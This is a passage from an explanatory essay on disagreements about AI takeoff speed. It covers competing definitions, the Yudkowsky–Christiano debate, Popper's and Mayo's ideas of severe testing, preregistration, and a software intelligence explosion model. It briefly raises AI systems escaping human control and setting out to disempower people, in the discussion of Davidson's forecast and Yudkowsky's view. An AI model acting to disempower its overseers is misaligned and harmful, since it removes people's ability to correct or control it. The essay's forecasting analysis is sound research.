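# Turning disagreements about AI takeoff speed into severe tests

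## What people disagree about when they disagree about takeoff

*Takeoff* is the transition from artificial intelligence (AI) of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Researchers disagree about how quickly and smoothly it will happen. This matters for planning because a government can adjust its policy along the way if it expects several years of visible, mounting change, but would have to prepare everything beforehand if it expects a jump over a few weeks. Most of the evidence so far fits several of the rival views, so some researchers have looked for predictions on which those views differ.

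Much of the wider argument about AI risk is now about takeoff. A decade ago it was largely about when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) would arrive. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) observes that even people who doubt the risk now often expect AGI within five or ten years. She suspects that many of them also expect AI to take a very long time to transform the physical world, which amounts to expecting a very slow takeoff.

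### Duration and shape

The phrase "takeoff speed" covers two questions. One is duration, the calendar time between two named levels of ability, which is naturally described as *fast* or *slow*. The other is shape, which is *gradual* if slightly weaker systems already have large effects before the most powerful ones arrive, and *sudden* if ability jumps with little lead-up.

A gradual takeoff can also be fast, and it can come early. Suppose researchers would need ten years to build a very powerful AI system if no earlier AI helped them. But weaker AI doubles the pace of research after four years, and raises it to four times the original pace after six. The researchers then do four years' worth of work in the first four years, another four years' worth in the next two, and the last two years' worth in six months. They finish after six and a half years, only two and a half years after AI first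 made a real difference to their research. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a familiar feedback loop in which useful AI speeds up AI research.

*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* uses Mount Everest to illustrate how change can be continuous but steep. Every point on the mountain's face is only a little higher or lower than the point a millimetre away, yet the face is dangerously steep to ski down. The comparison illustrates a forecast by Tom Davidson, who modelled takeoff for the funder Open Philanthropy. He predicted about three years between AI able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI able to do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that.

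Much of the confusion goes back to 2018, when the alignment researcher Paul Christiano used "slow takeoff" to mean a gradual one. He also happened to expect a longer wait for powerful AI, so readers could easily confuse the two ideas. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* warns that policymakers who hear "slow" will think they have more time, when a smooth takeoff may well be over sooner. One commenter under the essay remembers people recommending Christiano's view as the sensible alternative to science fiction, although it amounted to an industrial revolution a hundred times faster, which would take a year and a half if the original took about 150 years. Another commenter thought Christiano had five to ten years in mind. Several commenters wanted to replace the adjectives with a start, an end and a unit, as in "months-long takeoff".

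The date of arrival is also a separate question. One commenter imagines that human-level AI needs an enormous amount of computing power and superintelligence only about three times as much. Takeoff would then be smooth and last perhaps a year, but it might still be decades away.

### Definitions in use

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definition of duration in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He measured clock time from a roughly human-level system to one whose intelligence vastly exceeds that of all present humanity combined. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a catalogue of the competing usages, gives his three ranges: decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes, hours or days for a fast one. Bostrom tied these durations to a simple equation, which *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to his chapter, states as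 follows:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If human engineers supply constant effort and recalcitrance is also constant, intelligence grows linearly. Once the system itself supplies most of the effort, effort grows with intelligence, and intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and growth is linear again. Much of the disagreement about how long takeoff would last is therefore about recalcitrance, which researchers have since tried to quantify in models of a software intelligence explosion (AI progress that speeds up because AI improves its own software).

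Bostrom's endpoints are hard to identify in practice, because AI surpasses people at some tasks long before others. Christiano avoided them by looking at the world economy. He calls a takeoff "slow" if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling, and so on. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. That is around five times the recent rate Christiano cited in 2021, 3 to 4%, which doubles output in roughly twenty years. He called the negation of the criterion "fast", which leaves room for people who think output will never double in a single year, a position the catalogue labels "no takeoff".

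The two definitions can classify the same history in opposite ways. If AI short of human level doubles the economy over four years, and the later step from human level to superintelligence takes a week, takeoff is slow by Christiano's criterion and fast by Bostrom's. If instead one laboratory goes from human-level AI to superintelligence over two years without selling any of it, and the economy, which had been growing normally, doubles within months of the release, takeoff is moderate by Bostrom's criterion and fast by Christiano's. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND that language models drafted and researchers checked, makes the general point that the definitions diverge when ability grows inside laboratories ahead of deployment.

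Davidson separates growth in what AI could readily do (ability) from growth in what AI actually changes (effect). His interval from 20% to 100% of tasks measures growth in ability, since it counts a task as soon as AI could take it over, whether or not anyone lets it. He guessed that this growth would take about three years, and that AI would take about ten to go from actually doing 20% of economic tasks to doing more than 95%, provided the systems stay under human control. The second guess is longer because new technologies usually take a long time to spread, workers resist replacement, and people ought to be cautious about handing over decisions. If the systems do not stay under control, growth in effect may be faster than growth in ability, because AI that set out to disempower people would not wait for anyone to deploy it.

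Cotra prefers to measure takeoff by progress in physical technology. If AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers by mid-2028, Cotra asks, how many years of progress at the old human pace will fields such as batteries, materials and robotics then make in each calendar year? On the classic fast view, AI improves itself for some months while physical technology barely moves, and then centuries' worth of invention arrives within months, weeks or days. On the view that people call slow, the feedback loop also needs machines to build chips, factories and the rest of what AI runs on, so the world takes some years to become unrecognizable. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect research to speed up modestly, or expect automation only to keep it from slowing down.

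### The main positions and their reasons

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, expects a sudden and local takeoff, nicknamed "foom", in which a single system quickly outstrips everyone's ability to control it. He argued for this view against Christiano in a long written exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"*.

Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology of humans but less than 10% of the effect on their surroundings. Because natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, he infers that a modest addition to a chimp-like brain must have opened up many fields at once, and that AI developers could find something similar. He also thinks self-improvement has a threshold, like a nuclear pile. If each neutron releases 0.999 further neutrons on average, the reaction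 dies away, but in a nearly identical pile where the average is 1.001, it keeps growing. He expects weaker AI to have little effect on economic statistics. Designing a vaccine, for example, already takes about a day, and the rest of the delay is getting permission to sell it, which better design wouldn't shorten. In 2021, his central expectation was that the world economy would grow at about 5% a year until AI killed everyone.

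*Foom & Doom 1* (2025), a more recent defence of a sharp, local takeoff, is based on the claim that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has yet discovered. It argues that once someone finds this core, reaching superintelligence would take very little further research, so the jump would come even without a system rewriting itself. By contrast, in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress, the same step takes millions of person-years of research.

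Christiano agrees that growth eventually becomes explosive, but he disputes that the world will change little beforehand. He argues that before anybody has incredibly powerful AI, somebody will have "AI which is merely very powerful", and it will already have transformed the world. His reasons are partly commercial. If a company can raise a given sum to train a system that could take over the world, then six months earlier another company could profitably have spent half as much on a system that merely changed the world a great deal. Large, easy improvements also become rare once many well-funded teams are searching for them. He allows for jumps such as the one in the board game Go, where DeepMind's AlphaGo overtook the work of much smaller efforts, but expects fewer of them as investment grows. He expects AI to take over AI research at about the point where it works as fast as human researchers.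 Research might then double in pace, double again after another six months, and again three months after that.

Christiano argues that evolution wasn't trying to make chimps useful, and that a quantity nobody is optimizing can jump suddenly. AI companies optimize for usefulness directly, so he expects it to rise more steadily. Yudkowsky replies that the jump depends on which designs are possible, regardless of what is searching for them. That seems right, and it shows that a sudden jump could happen, but not that developers will reach it before lesser kinds of generality have proved valuable. Yudkowsky also grants that gradient descent, the training method behind current AI, somewhat favors the smoother path. Christiano's commercial argument has a gap too, because it assumes that investors can see the path in advance. Yudkowsky's counterexamples are prototypes developed outside the main effort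 in a large field, such as the Wright brothers' aircraft at a time when most spending on transport went elsewhere.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks AI could make world output double in a matter of months, so the label "slow", which he is often given, is misleading. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about concentration, because he considers it unlikely that one project, or even a handful, will get far ahead of everyone else. He treats AI as an input to the whole economy, like electricity, and reads history as a series of growth modes, each faster than the one before, and expects another. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* questions whether this extrapolation is justified, arguing that to predict the effect of a very large bomb on New York, one would start from the physics and economics of the blast and give much less thought to trends in earlier disasters. The objection is fair, but it applies to both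 sides, since neither yet has a causal model of AI progress that the other accepts.

A fourth group expects AI to spread slowly through the economy however able it becomes. In Sarma and colleagues' account, which draws on the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the obstacles are regulation, liability, the need to reorganize firms, and the time it takes to build factories and robots. Earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to transform the economy. People who think AI will spread rapidly answer that no earlier technology could help with its own adoption. Someone can hold the slow-diffusion view and still expect AI's ability to rise rapidly inside the laboratories. Researchers who expect persistent bottlenecks, by contrast, think ability itself could be held back. They argue that diminishing returns, or shortages of hardware and data, could put a decade or more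 between AI that fully automates research and superintelligence.

### Why the dispute resists testing

Near the end of their 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding something to bet on. Christiano had assumed that anyone who expects AI to end the world out of nowhere should also expect AI products to start earning $100 billion a year just as abruptly. Yudkowsky did not expect this, because he thought regulation and general sluggishness would hold such products back. That ruled out revenue, the easiest measure of an AI system's importance.

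Christiano and Yudkowsky tried forecasting the progress of Codex, OpenAI's new programming model. Christiano guessed that its revenue would ramp up to somewhere below $10 million a year, then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or leapt ahead within two. His confident claims were about what happens after AI passes the human range, and he expected turbulence before then.

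Christiano then proposed betting that the world economy would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. He thought this very likely, while Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to achieve, though possible under his model. But if growth stayed ordinary, Yudkowsky could not win the bet until the world ended. Christiano was willing to accept that their real disagreement might have no observable consequences before then, but said that in that case Yudkowsky should not claim credit for his worldview's predictions.

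Slow diffusion is awkward to test for a similar reason. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, which is consistent with rapid change. The economic statistics Sarma and colleagues review show no visible effect, which is consistent with slow change, but people who expect rapid change can explain this too by pointing out that electricity took decades to show up in productivity figures. For takeoff in ability, the same report recommends watching how much AI contributes to AI research, but the laboratories keep the best data on that private. A rising share of automated work is also ambiguous, since it may be the start of an acceleration or just what it now takes to keep up the old pace.

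### Credence, likelihood ratio and bits

Working out how far a result should change someone's view takes some arithmetic with *credences*, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff, by which he meant a sudden one. If every other outcome counts as gradual, his odds were about 2 to 1 in favor of a gradual takeoff.

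Suppose someone predicts that revenue from a new kind of AI product will rise steadily over the next five years, never more than tripling in a year. Suppose also that this has a 60% chance of coming true if takeoff will be gradual and a 15% chance if it will be sudden. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the result on one view divided by its probability on the other, here 60/15, or 4. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds. If revenue does rise steadily, odds of 2 to 1 in favor of gradual takeoff become 8 to 1, and a credence of 33% in sudden takeoff falls to 11%.

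The strength of evidence is often measured in *bits*, the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 2 is one bit and a ratio of 4 is two, so the steady revenue is two bits of evidence for gradual takeoff. Anyone who accepts the 60% and the 15% would update by the same two bits, whatever they believed before. Someone who was 90% confident of a sudden takeoff would drop to 69%.

If the prediction fails, the probabilities to compare are 40% and 85%. Their ratio favours a sudden takeoff by a little over 2 to 1, or about 1.1 bits, and raises credence in it from 33% to about 52%. If the two views had given the prediction 60% and 55%, its success would have supplied about an eighth of a bit and lowered that credence from 33% to 31%.

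The arithmetic also shows what frustrated Christiano about Codex. If believers in sudden takeoff say that a product's revenue could do anything, they spread their probability over many outcomes and give steady growth only a small share, so each year of steady growth counts against their view. They can reply that a theory about the final ascent doesn't predict sales of today's software. Steady growth would then be equally probable under both views, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 and no amount of steady growth would be evidence for either.

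## What makes a test severe

Steady growth in AI revenue cannot settle an argument between people who all expected it. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a result supports a theory only if the result would have been improbable without the theory, and he called tests that meet this standard *severe*. He thought that Freud's psychoanalysis and Marx's sociology could fit any observation (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022, *A Bayesian perspective on severity*). A Marxist of the kind he had in mind could explain both unrest among workers and its absence, so neither observation supported Marx's theory.

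### Popper's measure

Popper also proposed a way to measure severity, which Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper’s philosophy*, gives as follows:

Severity = p(e, hb) / p(e, b)

Here *e* is the evidence, *h* is the hypothesis, and *b* is background knowledge, meaning the conditions of the test and whatever other theories people accept for the time being. The numerator is the probability of the evidence given both the hypothesis and the background knowledge, and the denominator is its probability given the background knowledge alone. Because no probability is greater than 1, the measure cannot exceed 1 divided by the denominator. A theory that guarantees a result scores only 1.11 if the result was 90% likely on background knowledge alone, but 10 if it was 10% likely. Popper therefore asked for evidence whose probability on background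 knowledge was well below a half.

He also wanted tests to be *crucial*, meaning that an accepted rival theory predicts a conflicting result. The best-known example took place during the solar eclipse of 1919, when astronomers measured how far the sun bends light from distant stars. Newton's theory predicted a deflection of at most 0.87 arcseconds, and Einstein's predicted twice that.

Popper's measure is hard to apply to takeoff because it depends on how probable a result is on background knowledge alone. Physicists in 1919 could agree on what Newton's theory implied, but researchers who disagree about takeoff also disagree about this probability for most results, and each will tend to estimate it from their own view. A practical substitute is to use the rival's forecast probability as the denominator, which turns Popper's measure into the likelihood ratio between the two views.

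### Mayo's two conditions

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has adapted Popper's idea to statistics. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, sets two conditions for data to count as evidence for a claim. The data must agree with the claim, and the test must have been very likely to produce worse agreement if the claim were false. In *Beyond Probabilism and Performance* (2018), the opening chapter of her book on statistical inference, she illustrates the second condition with a Texan who shoots at the side of a barn and then paints a bull's-eye around each cluster of holes. She calls this "bad evidence, no test" because the holes agree perfectly with the claim that he is a good shot, but would have done so however badly he shot.

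Mayo measures severity with *error probabilities*, the probabilities that a method will lead to a mistaken conclusion. In the 1920s, Muriel Bristol-Roach told the statistician Ronald Fisher that she could taste whether the milk had gone into a cup of tea first. Suppose he had given her 16 cups and she had got 9 right. Someone guessing would do at least that well 40% of the time, so her score would be poor evidence of her ability. A guesser would get all 16 right about once in 65,000 attempts.

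The same data can test one claim severely and another hardly at all. Mayo imagines 100 measurements of the water leaving a plant's cooling system, with an average of 152 degrees Fahrenheit and a standard error of 1 degree. The claim that the true average is above 150 passes with a severity of about 0.98, because water at 150 degrees would have given a lower average 98% of the time. The claim that it is above 153 has a severity of only 0.16, because water at 153 degrees would have given a lower average only 16% of the time. Similarly, a measured doubling in the pace of AI research might severely test the claim that AI speeds up research at all, but barely test the claim that the speed-up will run away.

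Mayo also objects to treating victory over one rival as a severe test. Suppose one person believes that 90% of swans are white and another that all swans are black. One white swan refutes the second belief, and the likelihood ratio in favor of the first is infinite, but the bird is no reason to think that the figure is 90% and not 30%. Even after the 1919 eclipse, defenders of Newton had other explanations for the deflection, many of which fitted the data better than Einstein's prediction did, and physicists had to refute them separately. They had no stringent estimate of the deflection until radio observations of quasars in the 1960s. The takeoff debate also has more than two sides, so a milestone that counts heavily against Yudkowsky's view may not help decide between Christiano's and Hanson's.

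### A weak prediction and a strong one

Suppose that people who expect a gradual takeoff give a 95% chance that scores on AI benchmarks will keep rising next year, and people who expect a sudden takeoff give it 90%. Suppose also that the gradual camp gives a 60% chance that AI will have doubled the pace of progress in battery research by the end of 2028, and the sudden camp gives it 10%. These probabilities are invented, but they show how much two predictions can differ as tests.

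| Result | Probability if takeoff is gradual | Probability if takeoff is sudden | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks keep rising | 95% | 90% | 0.08 bits for gradual |
| Benchmarks stop rising | 5% | 10% | 1 bit for sudden |
| Battery milestone reached | 60% | 10% | 2.6 bits for gradual |
| Battery milestone missed | 40% | 90% | 1.2 bits for sudden |

Someone who starts with 50% on each view moves to 51% in favor of gradual takeoff if the benchmarks rise and to 86% if the battery milestone is reached. It would take about 33 independent successes like the benchmark result to equal one like the battery result. Rising benchmarks are therefore merely confirmatory, since they fit the gradual view but would very probably have occurred even if it were false. In Mayo's terms, if the sudden view were true, the benchmark prediction would have failed only 10% of the time, and the battery prediction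 90% of the time.

The battery milestone is a less severe test of the sudden view. The sudden view passes if AI misses the milestone, but it would have a 40% chance of passing even if takeoff were going to be gradual. Believers in a sudden takeoff would get stronger support if AI missed a milestone that the gradual camp considered almost certain. If the gradual camp gave a milestone a 95% chance and the sudden camp gave it 50%, a miss would favor the sudden view by 10 to 1, or 3.3 bits.

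### Severity from specific predictions

Bayesians, who update their credences by likelihood ratios, have often denied that severity matters, because on their account the likelihood ratio contains all the evidence. Van Dongen and colleagues argue instead that Bayesians should want severe tests, and that severity comes from specific, risky predictions.

An illustration from the psychologist Paul Meehl compares two theories about rain in Turin next month. One predicts rain on exactly three days, and the other predicts rain on the third, fourth and seventh. A 30-day month has about a billion possible patterns of wet and dry days. The first prediction allows 4,060 of them and the second allows only one, so the second would be far more impressive if it came true.

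Van Dongen and colleagues imagine a trial of two treatments for post-traumatic stress. A vague hypothesis puts the success rate of one treatment below 50% and the other above 50%. A specific hypothesis puts them at 20 to 30% and 70 to 80%. Each is compared with a baseline on which any pair of success rates is equally likely. If the treatments help 5 patients out of 20 and 15 out of 20, which fits both hypotheses well, the result favours the specific hypothesis over the baseline by 16.5 to 1 and the vague one by only 3.9 to 1. The ratio for the vague hypothesis can never exceed 4 to 1, however many patients take part, because the hypothesis covers a quarter of the possibilities. The ratio for the specific hypothesis can reach 4.4 to 1 with just four patients on each treatment. The specific hypothesis is also riskier, since its ratio drops quickly towards zero if the success rates fall outside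 its narrow ranges.

Like the vague hypothesis, a prediction that AI will have "large effects" before it becomes superintelligent rules out so little that its success could never be strong evidence.

To compare tests before the results are in, van Dongen and colleagues average the strength of the evidence over the possible results, whichever side it favors. For someone undecided between the two takeoff views, the benchmark prediction has an average of about 0.15 bits and the battery milestone about 1.7. (The value of information, a related measure, is about how much one person expects to learn.)

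They also criticize Mayo's own measure. Suppose, in the water example, that the normal temperature is 100 degrees and that 153 would be an emergency. They argue that a reading of 152 plainly calls for action, yet the claim that the water is above 153 still has a severity of only 0.16. Mayo replies that a reading so far from 100 would make her suspect the thermometer, and that 152 is poor evidence that the water is above 153, whatever the normal temperature is. She seems to be right about the evidence. The plant's managers should still act, because 152 degrees is itself dangerously close to 153.

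The two approaches may not need to be rivals. *Error and Inference* (2011), a review of a book on Mayo's philosophy, finds no reason why a significance test would satisfy her second condition if a *Bayes factor* would not. A Bayes factor is the likelihood ratio, averaged over any quantities that a hypothesis leaves open. The two approaches agree in many cases, but they differ when the researcher's conduct affects which results turn up.

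### Optional stopping

Optional stopping means checking the data as they come in and stopping when the result looks good. In an ordinary significance test, a researcher rejects the hypothesis of no effect if data at least as extreme as those observed would be unlikely without one, usually with a probability below 5%. A researcher who keeps collecting data until the result crosses that threshold will eventually succeed, even if there is no effect. Mayo considers such a result poor evidence because the method was bound to produce it. A strict Bayesian would draw the same conclusion from the data whether the researcher had planned to stop there or stopped because the result looked good.

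Van Dongen and colleagues accept that optional stopping doesn't affect Bayes factors. They think severity belongs in the planning, when researchers choose hypotheses that make contrasting predictions and design the experiment so that misleading evidence is improbable. In *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022), Mayo replies that this isn't enough, because searching through data for a pleasing pattern doesn't change the likelihood ratio either. Claims that nobody has tested properly will therefore pass under a definition of severity based on that ratio.

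Who is right matters less if both sides have fixed their forecasts in advance. Mayo cites a mathematical bound for two exact hypotheses, one of which must be true. The probability of getting a ratio of *c* or more in favor of the false one is at most 1/*c*. The bound holds even with optional stopping, as a variation on the battery example shows. Suppose a new milestone comes due every year, the gradual camp always gives it a 60% chance and the sudden camp 10%, and a believer in gradual takeoff plans to declare victory once the accumulated ratio reaches 6. If the sudden camp's probabilities are correct, each year multiplies the ratio by 6 with a probability of 10% and by 4/9 with a probability of 90%. The average multiplier is 1, so the ratio's expected value stays at 1 however long the believer waits. Waiting therefore raises the chance of a false victory from 10% in a single year to at most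 one in six.

Choosing the prediction after seeing the results weakens a test much more. Suppose a believer in gradual takeoff follows 20 independent indicators, each with a 60% chance of coming true if takeoff is gradual and a 10% chance if it is sudden, and publicizes only one that comes true. If the sudden view is correct, the chance of finding at least one is still 88%, yet the published success appears to favor gradual takeoff by 6 to 1. A Bayesian who knew about the search would instead compare the chances of finding at least one success, which are almost 100% on the gradual view and 88% on the sudden view, a ratio of only 1.1. Bayesians can therefore correct for selection only if they know about it.

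### Does preregistration make a test more severe?

The psychologist Daniel Lakens argues that preregistration lets other people judge how severe a test was, meaning how capable it was of proving a prediction wrong. He and his colleagues define preregistration strictly, as a complete description of the planned analysis, written by people who can show they had no access to the data. On this account, preregistering a weak prediction, such as that benchmarks will keep rising, does not make it a strong one.

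In an example from Rubin, a researcher runs three tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, and reports only the one that succeeded. The chance of at least one false positive across the three tests is 14%, so the lowest severity that the procedure guarantees falls from 0.95 to 0.86. Readers can see this from the original plan but not from the published result alone.

Rubin accepts this argument for severity in Mayo's sense, but not in Popper's. Popper's measure compares a hypothesis, evidence and background knowledge, so it doesn't matter when the researcher thought of the hypothesis or what result they hoped for. Other scientists can judge from the published argument whether the evidence was improbable given background knowledge and whether a serious rival hypothesis predicted something else. Popper did not expect individual scientists to be unbiased, but relied on their critics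 to have different biases.

This argument is persuasive for theories with definite consequences. Anyone could work out what Newton's theory implied about starlight, before the eclipse or after it. But nobody can deduce from "takeoff will be gradual" that the battery milestone has a 60% chance. That number is a forecaster's judgement, and if AI misses the milestone, the forecaster may sincerely remember having thought 30%. Critics need a dated record to find out what the original number was. Preregistration is therefore more useful for takeoff forecasts than Rubin's argument about Popper suggests.

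Rubin's other objection is that researchers often depart from their plans. In the studies he collects from psychology, neuroscience, medicine and research on gambling, about three-quarters of preregistered projects did so at least once. Researchers often have good reasons, such as data that violate the assumptions of the planned test. But if a researcher is willing to change the test whenever something unexpected happens, nobody knows how many tests the procedure includes, so nobody can calculate its error rate. Rubin concludes that a flexible preregistration is no more helpful than none for evaluating severity in Mayo's sense.

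Takeoff forecasts are exposed to this problem because a company may stop publishing the relevant figures, or a benchmark may disappear, before the date arrives. Rubin's conclusion still seems too strong. The error rate may have risen only a little, even if nobody can calculate it exactly, and readers who have the plan can at least see what changed and ask whether the change helped the forecaster. Rubin also warns that preregistration can give a lucky guess more credit than it deserves. That is a good reason for forecasters to explain how their probability follows from their view of takeoff. Without that explanation, a successful forecast is evidence for their intuition but little evidence for the view.

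Mayo agrees with Lakens that the reason for preregistration is severity. In *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*, she further concludes that researchers don't need to predict the result in advance when something else makes the test severe. One of her examples is a search through a full DNA database for a match with a criminal's DNA. The police name no suspect beforehand, and they use the same data to find the suspect and make the case. The match is still good evidence because a false match is extremely improbable. In another example, she worked out what kind of car had dented her Camaro by looking for a tail fin that fitted the dent, and argued that hardly anything else could have left a dent of that shape.

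The DNA example depends on very low error rates. If the police search a million profiles of innocent people with a test that wrongly matches one person in a billion, they will find a false match in about one search in a thousand. If the test wrongly matches one person in a million, they will find at least one false match in 63% of searches.

Arguments about takeoff rarely come with error rates like these. When Yudkowsky and Christiano argue about the leap from chimpanzees to humans, both are explaining a fact they already knew, and nobody can say how often a mistaken theory of takeoff would explain it equally well. Without that figure, a forecast is a much better test.

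### Error probabilities for something that happens once

It is unclear what it means to say that a test "would probably have failed" if a view of takeoff were false, because there will be only one passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. Fisher, by contrast, could have served Bristol-Roach as many cups of tea as he liked. The problem is general. As Rubin points out, we can speak of an error rate over a long series of repetitions only if we know what would count as a repetition. Popper observed that any single case has too many properties for us to tell, just by looking, which of them a repetition would have to share.

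Mayo answers that severity concerns what a test shows in the case at hand, not how often the method errs in the long run. In *Beyond Probabilism and Performance*, she imagines weighing herself on three scales before and after a trip to Britain. All three show a gain of at least four pounds, and all three correctly register the added weight when she holds three one-pound books. She can trust the result because a faulty scale would have disagreed with the others or got the books wrong. It would be absurd to say that this procedure is seldom wrong in the long run but gives her no evidence about her weight today.

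For a single milestone, the rival's own forecast is the closest thing to an error probability. When the sudden camp gives the battery milestone 10%, it is estimating how likely the milestone is if its view is correct. The severity of the test depends on the accuracy of that estimate. If the sudden view really implied a 30% chance, a success would favor gradual takeoff by 2 to 1 instead of 6 to 1. The forecasters' record on other questions offers a partial check, because events they give a 10% chance should happen about a tenth of the time.

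Several milestones together can make a more severe test than one. Suppose the gradual camp gives each of five milestones a 60% chance of being met, the sudden camp gives each a 10% chance, and both agree beforehand that two or more being met will count in favor of gradual takeoff. If the milestones are independent, the gradual view will pass this test 91% of the time if it is true, and only 8% of the time if the sudden view is true.

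The five milestones may not be independent. If they all depend on one thing, such as the supply of computer chips, they may succeed or fail together. If they always did, five successes would favor gradual takeoff by only 6 to 1, but treating them as independent would give a ratio of nearly 7,800 to 1. Mayo's scales are convincing because they would not all go wrong in the same way. A good set of milestones should likewise draw on different kinds of evidence, perhaps company revenue, the pace of research and progress in physical technology.

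A nineteenth-century example suggests a way to check whether a forecaster's successes are impressive. Dr Playfair had found a formula that seemed to relate the specific gravities of certain elements to their atomic weights. The philosopher C. S. Peirce paired the specific gravity of each element with the atomic weight of a different one, and found that the formula fitted these meaningless pairs about as often as the real ones. Someone could score a forecaster's predictions for 2027 against the events of 2025. If the predictions fit 2025 as well as 2027, they were probably too loose to test anything.

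Researchers can't observe repeated takeoffs, but they can simulate them. They can give a model of takeoff the gradual camp's assumptions, run it thousands of times while varying the uncertain quantities, and count how often a milestone occurs. They can then do the same with the sudden camp's assumptions. Van Dongen and colleagues recommend a similar procedure for planning experiments. In their example, which compares two groups of 36 people each, a moderate real effect would produce inconclusive evidence 55% of the time and misleading evidence almost 10% of the time. With 190 people in each group, both figures fall to 1% or less. If a takeoff simulation showed that a milestone was equally common under both sets of assumptions, researchers could avoid waiting years for a result that wouldn't help them decide between the two views.

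The resulting error probabilities are only as reliable as the model. If it leaves out an important factor, such as a war or a ban on chip exports, a milestone may be missed for reasons unrelated to either view. Mayo says the assumptions of a statistical model need separate checks. A model of takeoff is especially hard to check because nobody has yet observed a complete takeoff to compare it with.

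## Getting rival takeoff models to predict different things

Simulating a view of takeoff requires writing it as equations. One side stresses that AI will speed up AI research, and the other that good ideas get harder to find. Both effects are probably real, but the two sides disagree about which is stronger. A model can express much of that disagreement as a single number.

### From an argument to a number

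*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, illustrates the two opposing effects with a toy model. A fixed stock of computer chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two copies. The next doubling of efficiency might take six papers, which two copies would write in three months, and the one after that might take 18, which four copies would write in four and a half months. Progress would then slow even though the workforce keeps growing.

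Now suppose the next two doublings take only 3 papers and 4.5 papers. Both are still harder than the first, but they take one and a half months and a little over one month, respectively. If this pattern continued, efficiency would become infinite after eight months, so the model must stop applying before then.

Progress neither slows nor accelerates if each doubling of software quality takes exactly twice as much research as the last. Researchers use *r*, the returns to software research, for the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, so r is 1 in this steady case. In the toy model, r is about 0.6 when progress slows and 1.7 when it accelerates. Someone who expects sharply diminishing returns to AI research is in effect claiming that r is below 1.

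Software improves smoothly in the toy model, so r bears on whether takeoff will be fast or slow, but hardly at all on whether it will be gradual or sudden. Someone who believes, like Yudkowsky, that a modest discovery could open up many fields at once might accept any value of r for today's methods. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) acknowledge that their more elaborate model also leaves out the possibility that superhuman AI will find a radically new way of making progress.

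### The research equation

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and Forethought both use an equation that economists devised for technological progress in general. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write it for AI software as follows:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, E is the effective amount of research labour, and dA/dt is the speed at which software improves. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, which economists call stepping on toes. If λ is below 1, doubling research labour less than doubles the speed of improvement.

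While people do the research, E depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it, E depends on A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting A in place of E, and dividing by A to get proportional growth, gives:

Growth rate of software = c × A^(λ−β)

Whether software's growth rate rises or falls depends on r, which equals λ/β, and not on the constant c. If r is above 1, every improvement in software raises the growth rate. If r is below 1, software keeps improving but its growth rate falls, and if r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant.

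Researchers can estimate r before AI automates anything. If software quality and research effort have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of effort. At that stage, software progress doesn't create a feedback loop, because better software doesn't by itself produce more human researchers.

Davidson and Houlden add the computing power, or *compute*, that researchers need for experiments. In their version, research input is labour to the power α multiplied by compute to the power 1−α. If compute stays fixed, research input grows more slowly than labour, and r becomes λα/β. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the one before.

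### A worked example

Suppose AI has fully automated AI research, compute stays fixed, the difficulty exponent β is 1, and the first doubling of software quality takes six months. Each doubling then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the previous one. The table compares r = 1.2, which leads to an explosion, with r = 0.8, which doesn't.

| Doubling | Time if r = 1.2 | Time if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
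| Second | 5.2 months | 6.9 months |
| Third | 4.5 months | 7.9 months |
| Sixth | 3.0 months | 12.0 months |
| All six together | 26 months | 52 months |

The two models' predictions become very different only after more than a year. After one year, software would be about 4.5 times as good as at the start if r is 1.2, and 3.7 times as good if r is 0.8. After three years, it would be about 1,800 times as good if r is 1.2, and 24 times as good if r is 0.8.

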